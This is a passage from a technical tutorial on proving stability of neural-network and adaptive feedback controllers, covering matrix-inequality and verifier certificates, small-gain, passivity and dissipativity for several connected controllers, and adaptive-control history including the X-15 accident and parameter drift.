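Take the loop x(next) = 0.5x + w, where w is a neighbour's action. Nothing is known about the neighbour except that its action is never larger than half the error, so 0.25x² − w² ≥ 0. With V = x²,

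V(next) − V + 2(0.25x² − w²) = −(w − 0.5x)².

The right side is never positive and the bracket on the left is never negative, so V can't rise. If the bound on the neighbour is tighter than half, V must fall. This holds even if the neighbour is nonlinear or random.

Summing this equation over all steps gives a stronger result, because the bracket then needs to be non-negative only in total. The neighbour can therefore respond to old readings, as long as the total energy of its actions is at most a quarter of that of the errors. A neighbour with a gain below 0.5 cannot destabilize this loop, however late its readings arrive.

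The same approach works for a neural network, because each neuron's input v and output w satisfy w(v − w) ≥ 0, which is similar to the inequality LipSDP uses for changes in v and w. Writing this inequality for every neuron turns the loop into a linear system with a list of constraints. A semidefinite program then searches for a V and a multiplier for each constraint (like the 2 in the equation above) that together satisfy one matrix inequality.

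The method has to prove stability for everything that satisfies the inequalities, not just the policy being tested, so it can reject a stable policy. On the tank, the circle criterion certified slopes only up to 2, while a linear policy is stable up to a slope of 3.14.

### Training with a guaranteed disk margin

A disk margin also fits this form, since the unknown change in the loop is one more block with a limit on its output energy. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* uses this to require a margin during training. If the matrix inequality has a solution, the controller stabilizes every plant in the disk. Training repeats three steps:

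1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights to increase the reward.
2. A semidefinite program looks for a V that certifies the required disk margin for the new weights. If it finds one, training continues from there.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm moves the weights to nearby values that do have a certificate.

The last step is difficult because the matrix inequality contains products of the unknown weights and the unknown V, which a semidefinite program can't handle. A change of variables removes most of these products. The algorithm removes the rest by fixing the multiplier for the disk at its value from the last successful check.

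The method was tested in simulation on a cart that carries a flexible rod. The controller measured only the position of the rod's tip, and had two memory states and 16 neurons. The required disk margin was α = 0.353, which allows the gain to change by a factor of 1.43 either way (3 dB) and the phase by 20°. Each controller was trained three times.

| Controller | Certified margin | Average reward (maximum 4,000) |
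|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained neural networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Neural network with certified margin | 3 dB, 20° | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with certified margin | 3 dB, 20° | about 1,500 |

With the guarantee, the neural controller earned about a quarter less reward than the unconstrained networks, but 50% more than the linear controller. The rewards are a poor measure of how well each controller steadies the rod, because each of the 2,000 steps in an episode gives up to 1 point for keeping the state near zero and up to 1 point for using little force. A controller that did nothing would score 2,000 points for using no force, more than the linear controller's total reward.

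The certificate's plant model treats the cart and rod as one rigid mass and doesn't limit the force, whereas in the simulation the rod bends and the force can't exceed 20 newtons. The guarantee applies to the flexible rod only if the disk is large enough to contain these differences, and the matrix inequality does not check this. The margin is also well below the usual 6 dB and 45°, and adding a second identical pump to the tank would exceed it.

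Projection can also use simulation instead of a matrix inequality, which takes less computation. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) starts from a backup controller with a known Lyapunov function V and adds a network that initially outputs zero. After each training step, the method runs the new policy on a set of critical scenarios and adjusts the weights if V no longer falls fast enough. In a simple simulated test, it rejected harmful updates while the policy learned to imitate a malicious expert. The check needs no formula for the plant or the network, but it covers only the chosen scenarios, so it provides the same kind of evidence as repeated test runs.

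### Certifying a range of gains with a verifier

The two kinds of proof can be combined by using inequalities only for the unknown parts of the loop. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, did this for an inverted pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, analyses the pendulum and the network directly. An inequality describes only the motor's torque, which may differ from the command by up to 25%, so the proof covers every plant gain from 0.75 to 1.25.

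Training searches for the states and motor errors that come closest to violating the conditions, and adjusts the controller and V to remove the violations. When none remain, the algorithm simulates the loop from more distant states and enlarges the training region to include the states that return. The verifier checks only the finished controller. The researchers measured how large a set of starting angles and speeds they could certify.

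| Method | Certified area (rad × rad/s) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Verifier, same controller and same V | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Verifier, retrained V | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Verifier, retrained V and controller | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

Most of the tenfold improvement comes from the better method of proof, which certified a region 7.6 times as large for the same controller (first and second rows). Training both parts added another 35%. In a related test, which certified a limit on the loop's response to disturbances, the final region was 78 times as large as with the matrix inequality, and the verifier alone accounted for a factor of 51.

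The certified range of gains is narrower than the 3 dB of the rod on the cart, and the proof doesn't cover delay. The proof's inequality limits the motor's error at every instant to 25% of the current command. A lagging motor still pushes when the command passes through zero, which breaks this limit. The disk margin allows for lag because it limits only the total energy of the error. Junnarkar and colleagues list an extension to constraints over time as future work.

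### Larger networks

The pendulum and its controller together had only four state variables, and the verification took most of the two hours. Matrix inequalities are limited instead by the size of the network, because they grow with the number of neurons. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) ran out of memory on a laptop when they tried to solve the full inequality for a network with 80 layers of 50 neurons. They compress the earlier layers into a bound like those used to estimate Lipschitz constants, so the size of the remaining inequality depends only on the last two layers. This version handled a network with 5,000 layers.

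Control policies are usually much smaller than that, so the paper's spacecraft docking example is more relevant. An LQR controller steers the spacecraft, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The strength of each of the two thrust channels may be wrong by up to 5%, independently of the other. The L2 gain measures how strongly a thrust disturbance affects the spacecraft's position and speed. The full inequality gave an upper bound of 1.15 on this gain, and the compressed one gave 1.23. The small-gain method, which represents the network only by its Lipschitz constant, gave 1.79.

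Their proof shows that two runs of the loop approach each other. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the two runs converge to each other but never settle at a fixed point, because the uncertain part of the loop keeps changing. An engineer who needs the plant to reach a particular target has to show separately that at least one run reaches it.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

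A designer can avoid checking each policy by training within a family whose members are all stable. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) build such a family from a conventional controller that already stabilizes the plant. An observer, a model of the plant that receives the same commands, predicts each measurement. The network's only input is the "surprise", the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and its output is a correction added to the conventional controller's command.

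If the plant is linear and the model is exact, the model's prediction errors come only from outside disturbances. The network's own actions then never return to it as input, so a stable network can't create an oscillation, however strongly it reacts. Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), whose weights a standard training algorithm can adjust freely without making the network unstable. They call the resulting controller a Youla-REN, after Youla's classical description of all linear controllers that stabilize a linear plant.

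For linear plants, the structure can represent every controller whose closed loop gradually stops depending on its starting state and responds smoothly to its inputs. The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear plants whose state the controller can't fully measure. For these plants, a disturbance can make the surprises depend on the network's actions even if the model is exact. This creates a feedback loop through the network. In one counterexample, two runs with the same disturbance settle into different patterns, although both stay bounded.

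Barbara and colleagues also tested the method on a pole on a cart, with pole masses from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Because the model is wrong for most of these masses, they had to limit how strongly the network reacted. The resulting policies stayed stable and close to optimal over the whole range. A standard recurrent network added to the same conventional controller, without a stability guarantee, looked stable over the length of a training episode but diverged in longer runs with light poles.

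Stability by construction does not provide a margin. Barbara and colleagues also trained Youla-RENs on Doyle's plant, where the cost approached the optimum. The optimal controller belongs to the Youla-REN family, and with the weights they used, it tolerates a gain increase of less than 0.1%.

The one-line plant shows what happens when a neighbour is missing from the observer's model. Suppose the conventional controller is u = −0.5x and the network cancels the last surprise. With no neighbour, the surprises are pure disturbance. A neighbour with gain c creates surprises of −cx, which depend on the network's earlier actions, so the network becomes part of a feedback loop. The conventional controller alone tolerates neighbour gains up to 1.5, but adding the network lowers the limit to 0.75. A network that reacts ten times as strongly is just as stable when the model is exact, but a neighbour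 gain of 0.06 makes the loop diverge.

### A neighbour outside the model

Every method here proves stability for a stated plant and a stated range of departures from it.

| Work | Plant in the proof | Departures the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | known nonlinear equations | none |
| *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* | linear, rigid rod | disk margin of 3 dB and 20° |
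| Junnarkar and colleagues | pendulum in steps of 0.01 seconds | gain of 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Wang and colleagues, docking | linear | gain error of 5% in each thrust channel |
| Barbara and colleagues, cart and pole | linear, with a matching observer | the stated range of pole masses |

None of these models contains a second controller. If one acts on the real plant, the next state differs from the one in the proof, so the proof that V falls applies only if the neighbour's effect fits within the departures from the model that the proof covers. A margin of a few decibels is unlikely to be enough. On the tank, two other pumps tripled the plant's response near 2.6 radians per second.

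A neighbour can also add a state that V leaves out. V = x² certified the one-line loop for neighbour gains up to 1.5, assuming that the neighbour reacts to the current error. If the neighbour's readings arrive one step late, the upper limit for stability falls to 1. A gain of 1.2, well inside the certified range, then makes the error grow by about 10% per step. The next error now depends on the previous error as well as the current one, so a valid V would have to include both.

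Learning the plant from data only partly solves this. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to model an unknown plant and another to find the controller and V, which a solver then checks. If a neighbouring controller was running when the engineer recorded the data, the learned model would include its behaviour, but only at the settings it had then.

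A sounder approach is to make the neighbour's settings variables in the proof. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) does something similar for plants with changing parameters. It trains a controller and a Lyapunov function over a range of states and parameter values, and searches both for violations. The first stage of training stops when fewer than 1% of the sampled cases violate the condition and the search finds few new violations, so a proof would still have to rule out the remaining ones. Because the controller depends on the parameter, the policy in a shared plant would have to receive each neighbour's gain over a network or estimate it from the plant's response.

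Each added variable makes verification harder. If a verifier cut every variable into ten parts, a loop with four state variables would need 10,000 pieces. Three neighbours, each with an uncertain gain and delay, would add six variables and raise the total to 10 billion, not counting the neighbours' internal states. Real verifiers split only where needed, so they would use fewer pieces, but the number would grow in a similar way.

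## Certifying several connected controllers: small-gain, passivity and dissipativity

Including three neighbouring controllers with uncertain settings in one proof multiplied the verifier's work by about a million. The designer also had to know how each neighbour works, which competing manufacturers rarely share. Compositional methods avoid both problems. Each owner proves one property of its own part, such as a limit on how much it amplifies signals, and a short calculation combines these properties into a proof for the whole system. Owners can keep their designs secret because they disclose only these properties.

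### Multiplying the gains

The simplest rule of this kind is the small-gain theorem. Suppose parts A and B form a loop, so that the output of each is the input of the other. If A has an L2 gain of 0.8 and B one of 1.1, a signal comes back from each trip round the loop at no more than 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of its size, measured as the square root of its total energy. A disturbance of size 1 at A's input then builds up to at most

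1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … = 1/(1 − 0.88) ≈ 8.3.

By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable whenever the product of the gains is below 1. The theorem holds for nonlinear and time-varying parts, and for any constant delay between them, because a delay postpones a signal without enlarging it.

If B's owner retunes it to a gain of 1.3, the product rises to 1.04 and the proof no longer applies, but the loop may still be stable. Suppose each part is a simple lag with a time constant of one second. If B's output opposes the signal that caused it, disturbances die away, halving about every 0.7 seconds. If it reinforces that signal, they grow by 2% per second. The gains are the same in both cases, so a test that uses only the gains cannot tell them apart.

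The owners could instead agree on gain limits in advance, say 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, which multiply to 0.96. B's owner can then change anything inside B, including a neural network's weights, as long as B's gain stays below 1.2.

The small-gain theorem does not cover the tank, whose gain has no limit, but a different property does.

### Passivity

A passive part never gives out more energy than was put in. Energy here means the product of the part's input and output, added up over time, and it need not be physical energy.

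Let x be the tank's level above target, u the net flow into it, and ½x² the stored energy. The stored energy changes at the rate x·u, so it rises only by what the flow supplies, which makes the tank passive. A pump that acts without delay and always opposes the error makes x·u negative, so it can only lower the stored energy. The first section's four pumps, which oscillated together, would therefore be stable without the delay, and so would 400 of them. Each owner would only have to state that its pump never adds water when the level is above target and never removes it when the level is below.

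The passivity theorem generalizes this by showing that two passive parts that oppose each other in a loop form a passive whole. But a passive whole can still oscillate. If a controller adds up the error over time in a variable z and sets the flow to −z, both the tank and the controller are passive, and their total energy, ½x² + ½z², never changes, so the level swings forever. *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures* (Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) therefore uses a stricter condition, output-strict passivity, which requires a part to lose energy at a rate of at least ε times its squared output, for some positive ε. Such a part has an L2 gain of at most 1/ε and forms a stable loop with any passive part.

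With the half-second pump delay, the tank is no longer passive, because water the pump was told to add keeps arriving after the level has passed its target. A passivity index measures a part's shortage or excess of passivity. The delayed tank has a shortage of 0.5, meaning it may give out up to 0.5u² more than it receives. A pump that opposes the error with a slope of at most β absorbs at least u²/β, so it has an excess of 1/β. The loop is stable if the excess is larger than the shortage, so β must be below 2, the same limit the circle criterion gave.

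When several pumps share the tank, their slope limits add up and the total must stay below 2, so four owners could each take a limit just under 0.5. Linear analysis allows a total of 3.14 but needs the full design of every pump. Using only the slope limits therefore gives up about a third of the usable gain.

### One test for any network

Dissipativity, which Jan Willems introduced in 1972, covers both kinds of property. A part with input u and output y is dissipative if it has a storage function, an energy-like function of its state that is never negative and never rises faster than a stated supply rate w(u, y). When the supply rate is zero, a storage function that is positive away from the target is a Lyapunov function. Other supply rates describe the properties above.

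| Supply rate w(u, y) | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| γ²u² − y² | L2 gain of at most γ |
| uy | passivity |
| uy − εy² | passivity with an excess of ε |
| uy + 0.5u² | the delayed tank's shortage of 0.5 |

The test for a network uses each part's supply rate and a matrix M that records the connections, so that u = My gives every part's input from all the outputs. The network is stable if the supply rates, each multiplied by a positive weight, add up to less than zero whenever the outputs are not all zero, because the weighted sum of the storage functions then decreases. For quadratic supply rates, this condition is a single matrix inequality whose size depends on the number of outputs, not on the complexity of each part.

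For parts A and B, with a weight of p on A and 1 on B, the sum is

p(0.64y_B² − y_A²) + (1.21y_A² − y_B²).

The combined supply rate is negative for any p between 1.21 and 1.56. Once B's gain rises to 1.3, p would have to be both above 1.69 and below 1.56, which is impossible, so the test fails. But if the two lags oppose each other, their owners can state that both are passive. The supply rates then cancel, because each lag receives the energy the other supplies. Each lag also loses some energy, so the loop is stable at any gain.

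The same cancellation works in a network of any size if every link from one part to another has an equal and opposite link back. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) lists communication networks, flexible-joint robots and power generators among the structures for which the matrix test holds for any number of parts.

Owners often don't know in advance which property of their part will help the network most. Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, describe a search that works like a negotiation:

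1. A coordinator proposes a supply rate for each part.
2. Each owner returns the closest supply rate that its part actually satisfies.
3. The coordinator runs the matrix test on the returned rates. If it fails, the coordinator adjusts the proposals and repeats.

The coordinator needs the connections and the supply rates, but not the equations inside any part.

Meissen and colleagues tried this on 100 randomly connected networks, each with 50 passive, lightly damped parts joined by equal and opposite links, and the search certified all 100 within 65 rounds. These networks are far from meeting the small-gain condition, because each part amplifies signals at its resonance at least fivefold and the random links amplify them further. Meissen and colleagues also certified 200 networks of 100 nonlinear parts each, but they had built these so that a proof existed and then disguised it by rescaling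 the signals. The result shows that the search can find a proof when one exists, but not how often real networks have one.

For linear parts, Meissen and colleagues prove that the test succeeds exactly when the network has a quadratic storage function that is a sum of one term per part. *On Structured Lyapunov Functions and Dissipativity in Interconnected LTI Systems* (2019) proves a similar converse for networks without cycles. But a stable network may have no such function, in which case the test fails.

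### Neural controllers that are passive for any weights

A simple way to make a neural pump controller passive is to make it monotone, so that its response grows with the error. Non-negative weights and increasing activation functions guarantee this, and subtracting the network's output at zero error makes the controller oppose any error.

Meissen and colleagues' proof for a line of 20 vehicles shows that a certificate may need little information about each controller. Each vehicle adjusts its speed according to the distance to the vehicles in front and behind. The proof assumes only that this response increases with distance, so it would also cover monotone neural networks. The vehicles' steady speeds and gaps depend on every response in the line, so no owner knows them in advance. The proof works without these values because it requires each part to be dissipative around every possible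 operating point.

A controller with memory needs more structure. Furieri, Galimberti and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed neural network control with dependability guarantees*, use the port-Hamiltonian form, which physicists and engineers use to describe how energy flows between parts. The controller has an internal state ξ and an energy function H(ξ), which can be a deep neural network. Writing g for the slope of H, the controller is

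dξ/dt = (J − R)g + Ky, u = −Kᵀg,

where y is the plant's output and u is the controller's action. The matrix J satisfies Jᵀ = −J, so it moves energy around inside the controller without adding any. The matrix R can only remove energy. Together they give

dH/dt = −gᵀRg − uᵀy.

The controller's energy rises by at most the energy the plant supplies. A passive plant's energy rises by at most uᵀy, so the two terms cancel and their total energy never rises. This holds for every choice of weights, so training can use ordinary gradient methods and stop at any time.

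In simulation, Furieri and colleagues trained 12 robots to move into formation within five seconds, each exchanging information with only two others. The loop stayed stable even when they stopped training after 5% of the usual time. An ordinary neural controller trained for comparison could become unstable when the simulation ran ten times longer than the training episodes. The guarantee does not cover collisions, which the reward only discouraged. From slightly different starting positions, the robots avoided collisions in 95% of runs. The robots were physically separate and interacted only through their controllers, which makes this an easier case than a shared plant.

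Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate add enough damping to this form to guarantee any desired L2 gain. They set ε to 0.85, which limits the gain to 1.18, and trained controllers to synchronize 64 simulated oscillators. The controllers succeeded on four network layouts, and the oscillators stayed synchronized after the three-second training horizon.

### Training under a dissipativity constraint

The port-Hamiltonian form guarantees stability only if the plant is passive or has a known gain. If the plant has neither property, training can impose one on the policy and plant together. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) does this by projecting the weights after each training step, as in the previous section. The designer chooses the supply rate between an outside disturbance and a measured output. If a neighbour connects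 to the plant at those two points, the neighbour's owner needs to know only that supply rate. The reward can be computed with a more detailed simulator than the model used in the proof.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, first train neural networks to represent the plant's storage function and supply rate, using a solver to search for violations of the dissipativity inequality. They then compute the controller directly from the supply rate with a formula. This controller stabilizes every plant that satisfies the same inequality, so it does not need retraining if a neighbouring controller changes the plant without violating the inequality. The method handles a single plant and needs its full state.

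The model used in the proof can also be learned. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (2026) trains models of a system that stay dissipative throughout training. A proof based on such a model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

### Training on five, running a hundred

Passivity lets a network grow without a new proof. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for parts that are not passive. It gives each part i its own Lyapunov function V_i and trains it, together with the controller, so that V_i falls whenever it is at least χ times the value of every neighbour's function, for some χ below 1. The part with the largest value always meets this threshold, so the largest value falls until all of them reach zero. The training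 condition is a small-gain condition, in which χ limits how strongly neighbours can push a part away from its target.

The check on each part involves only its immediate neighbours, so a controller trained on a small network can run on a larger one made of similar pieces. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues trained controllers on a convoy of five trucks and a group of four drones, then tested them on 100 trucks and 100 drones. They report tracking errors up to 75% lower than those of reinforcement learning methods. A centralized controller for the 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours to train. The compositional method had the highest reward on three of the four small test systems. On the fourth, five connected microgrids, its reward was 9% lower than that of a reinforcement learning method with a learned Lyapunov function.

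The proofs behind these results are weaker than the word "certificate" suggests, because the training checked the condition only at sampled states. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues therefore call their functions candidates. The method also requires known dynamics, and the certificate carries over to a larger network only if each new part matches a part of the small one.

Cao and Furieri (2025), in *Distributed Control of Network Systems in the Space of Stabilizing Graph Neural Network Policies*, prove stability for any network weights. Their controller uses two graph neural networks, which combine each agent's data with its neighbours' using the same weights for every agent, and so can run on any number of agents. One network sets the direction of each action and the other sets its size. The size depends only on past disturbances and decays when they stop, so the system stays stable whatever direction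 the first network outputs.

They trained on five simulated agents that had to reach targets without colliding, then tested on five, seven and ten.

| Agents | Reward with the guarantee | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 274 | 204 |
| 7 | 371 | 267 |
| 10 | 503 | 352 |

The reward per agent fell by 8% from five to ten agents with the guarantee, and by 14% without it. The version without the guarantee also lacked a simple stabilizing controller that steered each agent to its target, which may explain part of the difference.

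The proof assumes that the plant is already stable and that the controller can compute the disturbances exactly from a model. A neighbour missing from the model would break the second assumption, as it did for the Youla-REN controllers in the previous section.

None of these studies found a large loss of performance, but all used simulations, mostly with parts that a single team had designed.

### Delay

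The tank's passivity shortage equals its delay in seconds. If the pump delay doubles to one second, the total slope that the proof allows falls from 2 to 1, and every owner's share halves. The limits that the pump owners accept are therefore valid only while the tank's operator keeps the delay at or below the value assumed in the proof.

Reading the sensor only at intervals has a similar effect. The controller that sets the flow to −z made the level swing at a constant size, but if it reads the level and updates its output only ten times a second, the swing grows by 5% per second. Port-Hamiltonian controllers also lose their guarantee when they run on a computer that updates too slowly. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate leave digital implementation to future work.

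Engineers developed the scattering transformation to handle communication delay in remotely operated robot arms. Suppose a controller and a plant exchange a reading v and a command f. With the transformation, one end sends (v + f)/√2 and the other returns (v − f)/√2. The power entering the link, v·f, is half the difference between the squares of these two signals. A constant delay leaves the energy of each signal unchanged, so the link is passive however long the delay is. A varying delay can stretch a signal and increase its energy, so the ends have to scale it down.

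Both ends must use the same transformation, so the owner of the neighbouring controller has to cooperate. The transformation also can't help with the pump delay, because the water doesn't pass through software that could apply it.

### Large networks and looser tests

Small-gain limits can become very strict as a network grows. If each of n parts receives the full output of all the others, each part's gain has to stay below 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.11 for ten parts and 0.01 for a hundred. This limit is exact when all the signals reinforce one another, because a network above it can diverge. If the links are instead equal and opposite, passive parts need no gain limit.

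Even a well-chosen supply rate can give a bound that is too conservative. For the 20 vehicles, Meissen and colleagues certified that the gain from a push on the last vehicle to the first is at most 0.71. The largest gain they found by searching over linear responses was 0.49, so the true worst case lies between these two values.

A looser test lets each owner state different limits for different frequencies. If A's gain is 0.8 for slow signals and 0.2 for fast ones, while B's is 0.5 for slow signals and 1.3 for fast ones, the product is 0.4 at low frequencies and 0.26 at high ones. The loop is therefore stable, although the overall limits multiply to 1.04. Integral quadratic constraints with filters can express these frequency-dependent limits. Meissen and colleagues give an example of two linear parts with a combined gain of 0.862. No test with constant supply rates can certify a gain below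 1 for this example, but one with filters certified 0.863. Filters make the calculation larger: 30 parts with five filters each lead to 47,490 unknowns, which semidefinite programs can still handle. They also require each owner to reveal more about its design.

### After an update

An update can break a proof even if the old and new versions both satisfy the stated property. In the undelayed tank example, a controller that sets the flow to −kz is passive at k = 1 and at k = 4. But its stored energy is ½kz², so raising k from 1 to 4 while z is large quadruples that energy at once. If the controller raises k each time z peaks and lowers it each time z passes zero, the swings in the level double in size about every 2.4 seconds.

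Furieri and colleagues' guarantee excludes this by requiring the weights to stay fixed after training. An owner who updates a controller in service can reset its internal state so that the stored energy doesn't rise. In this example, halving z when k rises to 4 is enough.

An owner may also install a version that no longer satisfies the property at all, by mistake or because a test missed the violation. A small program between the policy and the actuator can enforce the limit. For the pumps, it would block any flow in the wrong direction and cap the rest at the owner's share of the slope, for example 0.49 times the error. Four pumps with this limiter are stable together, even with the half-second delay, whatever their neural networks output. The cap slows the response. A pump working alone at this slope takes more than twice as long to halve a disturbance as one with a slope of 1.

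To enforce an L2 gain of γ, the limiter keeps a running total of γ² times the squared input minus the squared output, and reduces any output that would make the total negative. This enforces the gain limit for any policy and any sequence of updates. But after a long period of small outputs the total is large, and a faulty update could then produce one large burst of output without exceeding the limit. The total therefore needs a cap, which makes the limiter stricter than the theorem requires.

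## Controllers that keep learning in operation: what adaptive control found

An owner can check each new version of a controller's software before installing it, but can't do the same for changes a controller makes to its own settings while it runs. Engineers have built such self-adjusting controllers, called adaptive controllers, since the 1950s, and they encountered the stability problems of online learning decades before anyone trained a deep policy.

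The first applications were in aircraft. A control surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air does little in thin air, so no single gain suits every altitude. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early answer from 1958, the MIT rule. It compares the plant's output with that of a reference model, a simulation of the response the designer wants. If e is the difference between them, the rule changes each controller setting θ at the rate

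dθ/dt = −γe · ∂e/∂θ,

where γ is the adaptation rate. This moves θ in the direction that reduces e², much as training moves a network's weights in the direction that reduces its loss. The adjustment is itself a feedback loop with its own gain and lag. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that it can become unstable, especially if there is enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting.

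### An aircraft that flew close to its stability limit

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, explain that its designers wanted the highest stable gain at every point of the flight. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected an oscillation at about half a cycle per second, where the designers expected instability, and then lowered them. By design, it therefore ran with almost no gain margin. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, particularly during re-entry.

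On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin, and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 adaptive controller started an oscillation that drove the control surfaces from limit to limit as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

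Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation, and note that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. They also blame the untested experiment, the cockpit displays and a ground crew that did not abort the flight. Adams would probably have avoided the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Dydek and colleagues reproduced most of the events in simulation by removing 80% of one control surface's effectiveness. They also say a modern adaptive controller would have flown every X-15 flight safely, but their evidence is that it recovered from the same simulated failure.

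*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the X-15 crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. A single accident with so many causes is weak evidence about adaptive control in general, and the stronger evidence came from theory.

### What the stability proofs assumed

From the 1960s, researchers replaced the MIT rule with rules derived from Lyapunov functions, and by about 1980 they had stability proofs for a wide range of adaptive controllers. A small example shows how these work. Let the plant be dy/dt = −ay + 2u, with a target of zero and an unknown number a. The controller is u = −ky, and it adjusts its own gain by

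dk/dt = y².

The gain rises as long as there is any error. Choose any number k* large enough that a + 2k* is positive, and let V = ½y² + (k − k*)². Then

dV/dt = −(a + 2k*)y²,

which is never positive. Both y and k therefore stay bounded, and y goes to zero, whatever the value of a. The controller needs to know neither a nor k*.

The proof assumes that the plant has no disturbances and no dynamics beyond the one equation. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) identified the general form of this assumption in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Such proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which determines its phase lag at very high frequencies. In discrete time, the plant's delay had to be an exact, known number of sampling periods. No real plant meets these conditions exactly.

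### How a gain drifts past its limit

Rohrs and colleagues took the plant 2/(s + 1), which is the equation above with a = 1, and put a second part in series with it:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The added part is well damped and about 15 times as fast as the original plant, so a designer would normally leave it out. But it adds phase lag. Under proportional feedback, the loop's characteristic polynomial is

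s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k,

and by Routh's test, a standard check on the coefficients, the loop is stable as long as 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k. The limit is k = 17.03, where the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. Without the added part, any positive gain would be stable.

In one simulation, the target was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 acted on the output. The gain k started at 0.65, which leaves a gain margin of 26. With feedback, the output y settles at 3/(1 + 2k), which is never zero, so y² stays positive and the gain keeps rising. The following course assumes that the output has settled at each moment.

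| Time | Gain k | Output | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 26 |
| 10 s | 3.6 | 0.37 | 4.7 |
| 100 s | 8.3 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| 400 s | 13.4 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 800 s | 17.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

During parameter drift, the output keeps improving until the controller starts to oscillate, so an operator who watches only the error gets no warning. Sensor noise also causes drift, because its square is never negative. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.3 would therefore take about 22 hours to destabilize the loop, which is longer than most acceptance tests last.

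They also found that the loop can become unstable without a disturbance. When the target contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the output and the gains grew until the loop became unstable, even though the gains were still well inside the stable range given by linear analysis. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not cause instability.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that a physical system under these algorithms would eventually become unstable. In the 1985 version, which had the same title, they softened this conclusion and acknowledged that a sufficiently varied target signal might overcome some of the problems.

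### Why the trouble can come in bursts

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström attributed the drift to a lack of information. The controller in the example has two adjustable gains, k_r and k, and computes u = k_r·r − ky, where r is the target and y is the output. If the target is constant, the output settles at 2k_r·r/(1 + 2k), which equals r whenever the gains lie on the line k_r = k + 0.5. This line includes k_r = 1.15 with k = 0.65, but also k_r = 17.5 with k = 17, which leaves no stability margin. The settled error is zero everywhere on the line, so adaptation does not correct the gains when small disturbances push them along it.

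In some adaptive loops, this leads to bursting:

1. The plant is quiet, and noise slowly carries the gains along the line.
2. The gains cross the stability limit, and an oscillation starts to grow.
3. The oscillation gives the controller much more information than the quiet period did, so the adaptation moves the gains back to stable values.
4. The plant becomes quiet again, and the drift resumes.

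An engineer who sees such a burst may look for an outside cause, because the controller worked for hours before it and works again afterwards. The loop with dk/dt = y² can't recover this way, because its gain can only rise.

### The repairs and their prices

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two broad kinds of repair that researchers developed in the 1980s: changing the adaptation rule and keeping the target signal varied. The table shows some simple versions applied to the example with the constant disturbance of 3.

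| Change to the rule | What happens to the gain | Gain margin left |
|---|---|---|
| None | passes 17.03 after about 800 s | none |
| Dead zone: no adaptation while the error is below 0.5 | stops at 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Leakage: dk/dt = y² − 0.01k | settles at about 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Projection: the gain can't exceed 8.5 | stops at 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Normalization: dk/dt = y²/(1 + y²) | passes 17.03 after about 815 s | none |
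| Adaptation 100 times slower | passes 17.03 after about 22 hours | none |

A dead zone works if the designer knows how large the disturbances are. The one in the table stops the drift for constant disturbances up to about 17, but a larger disturbance restarts it. The controller also never corrects errors inside the zone.

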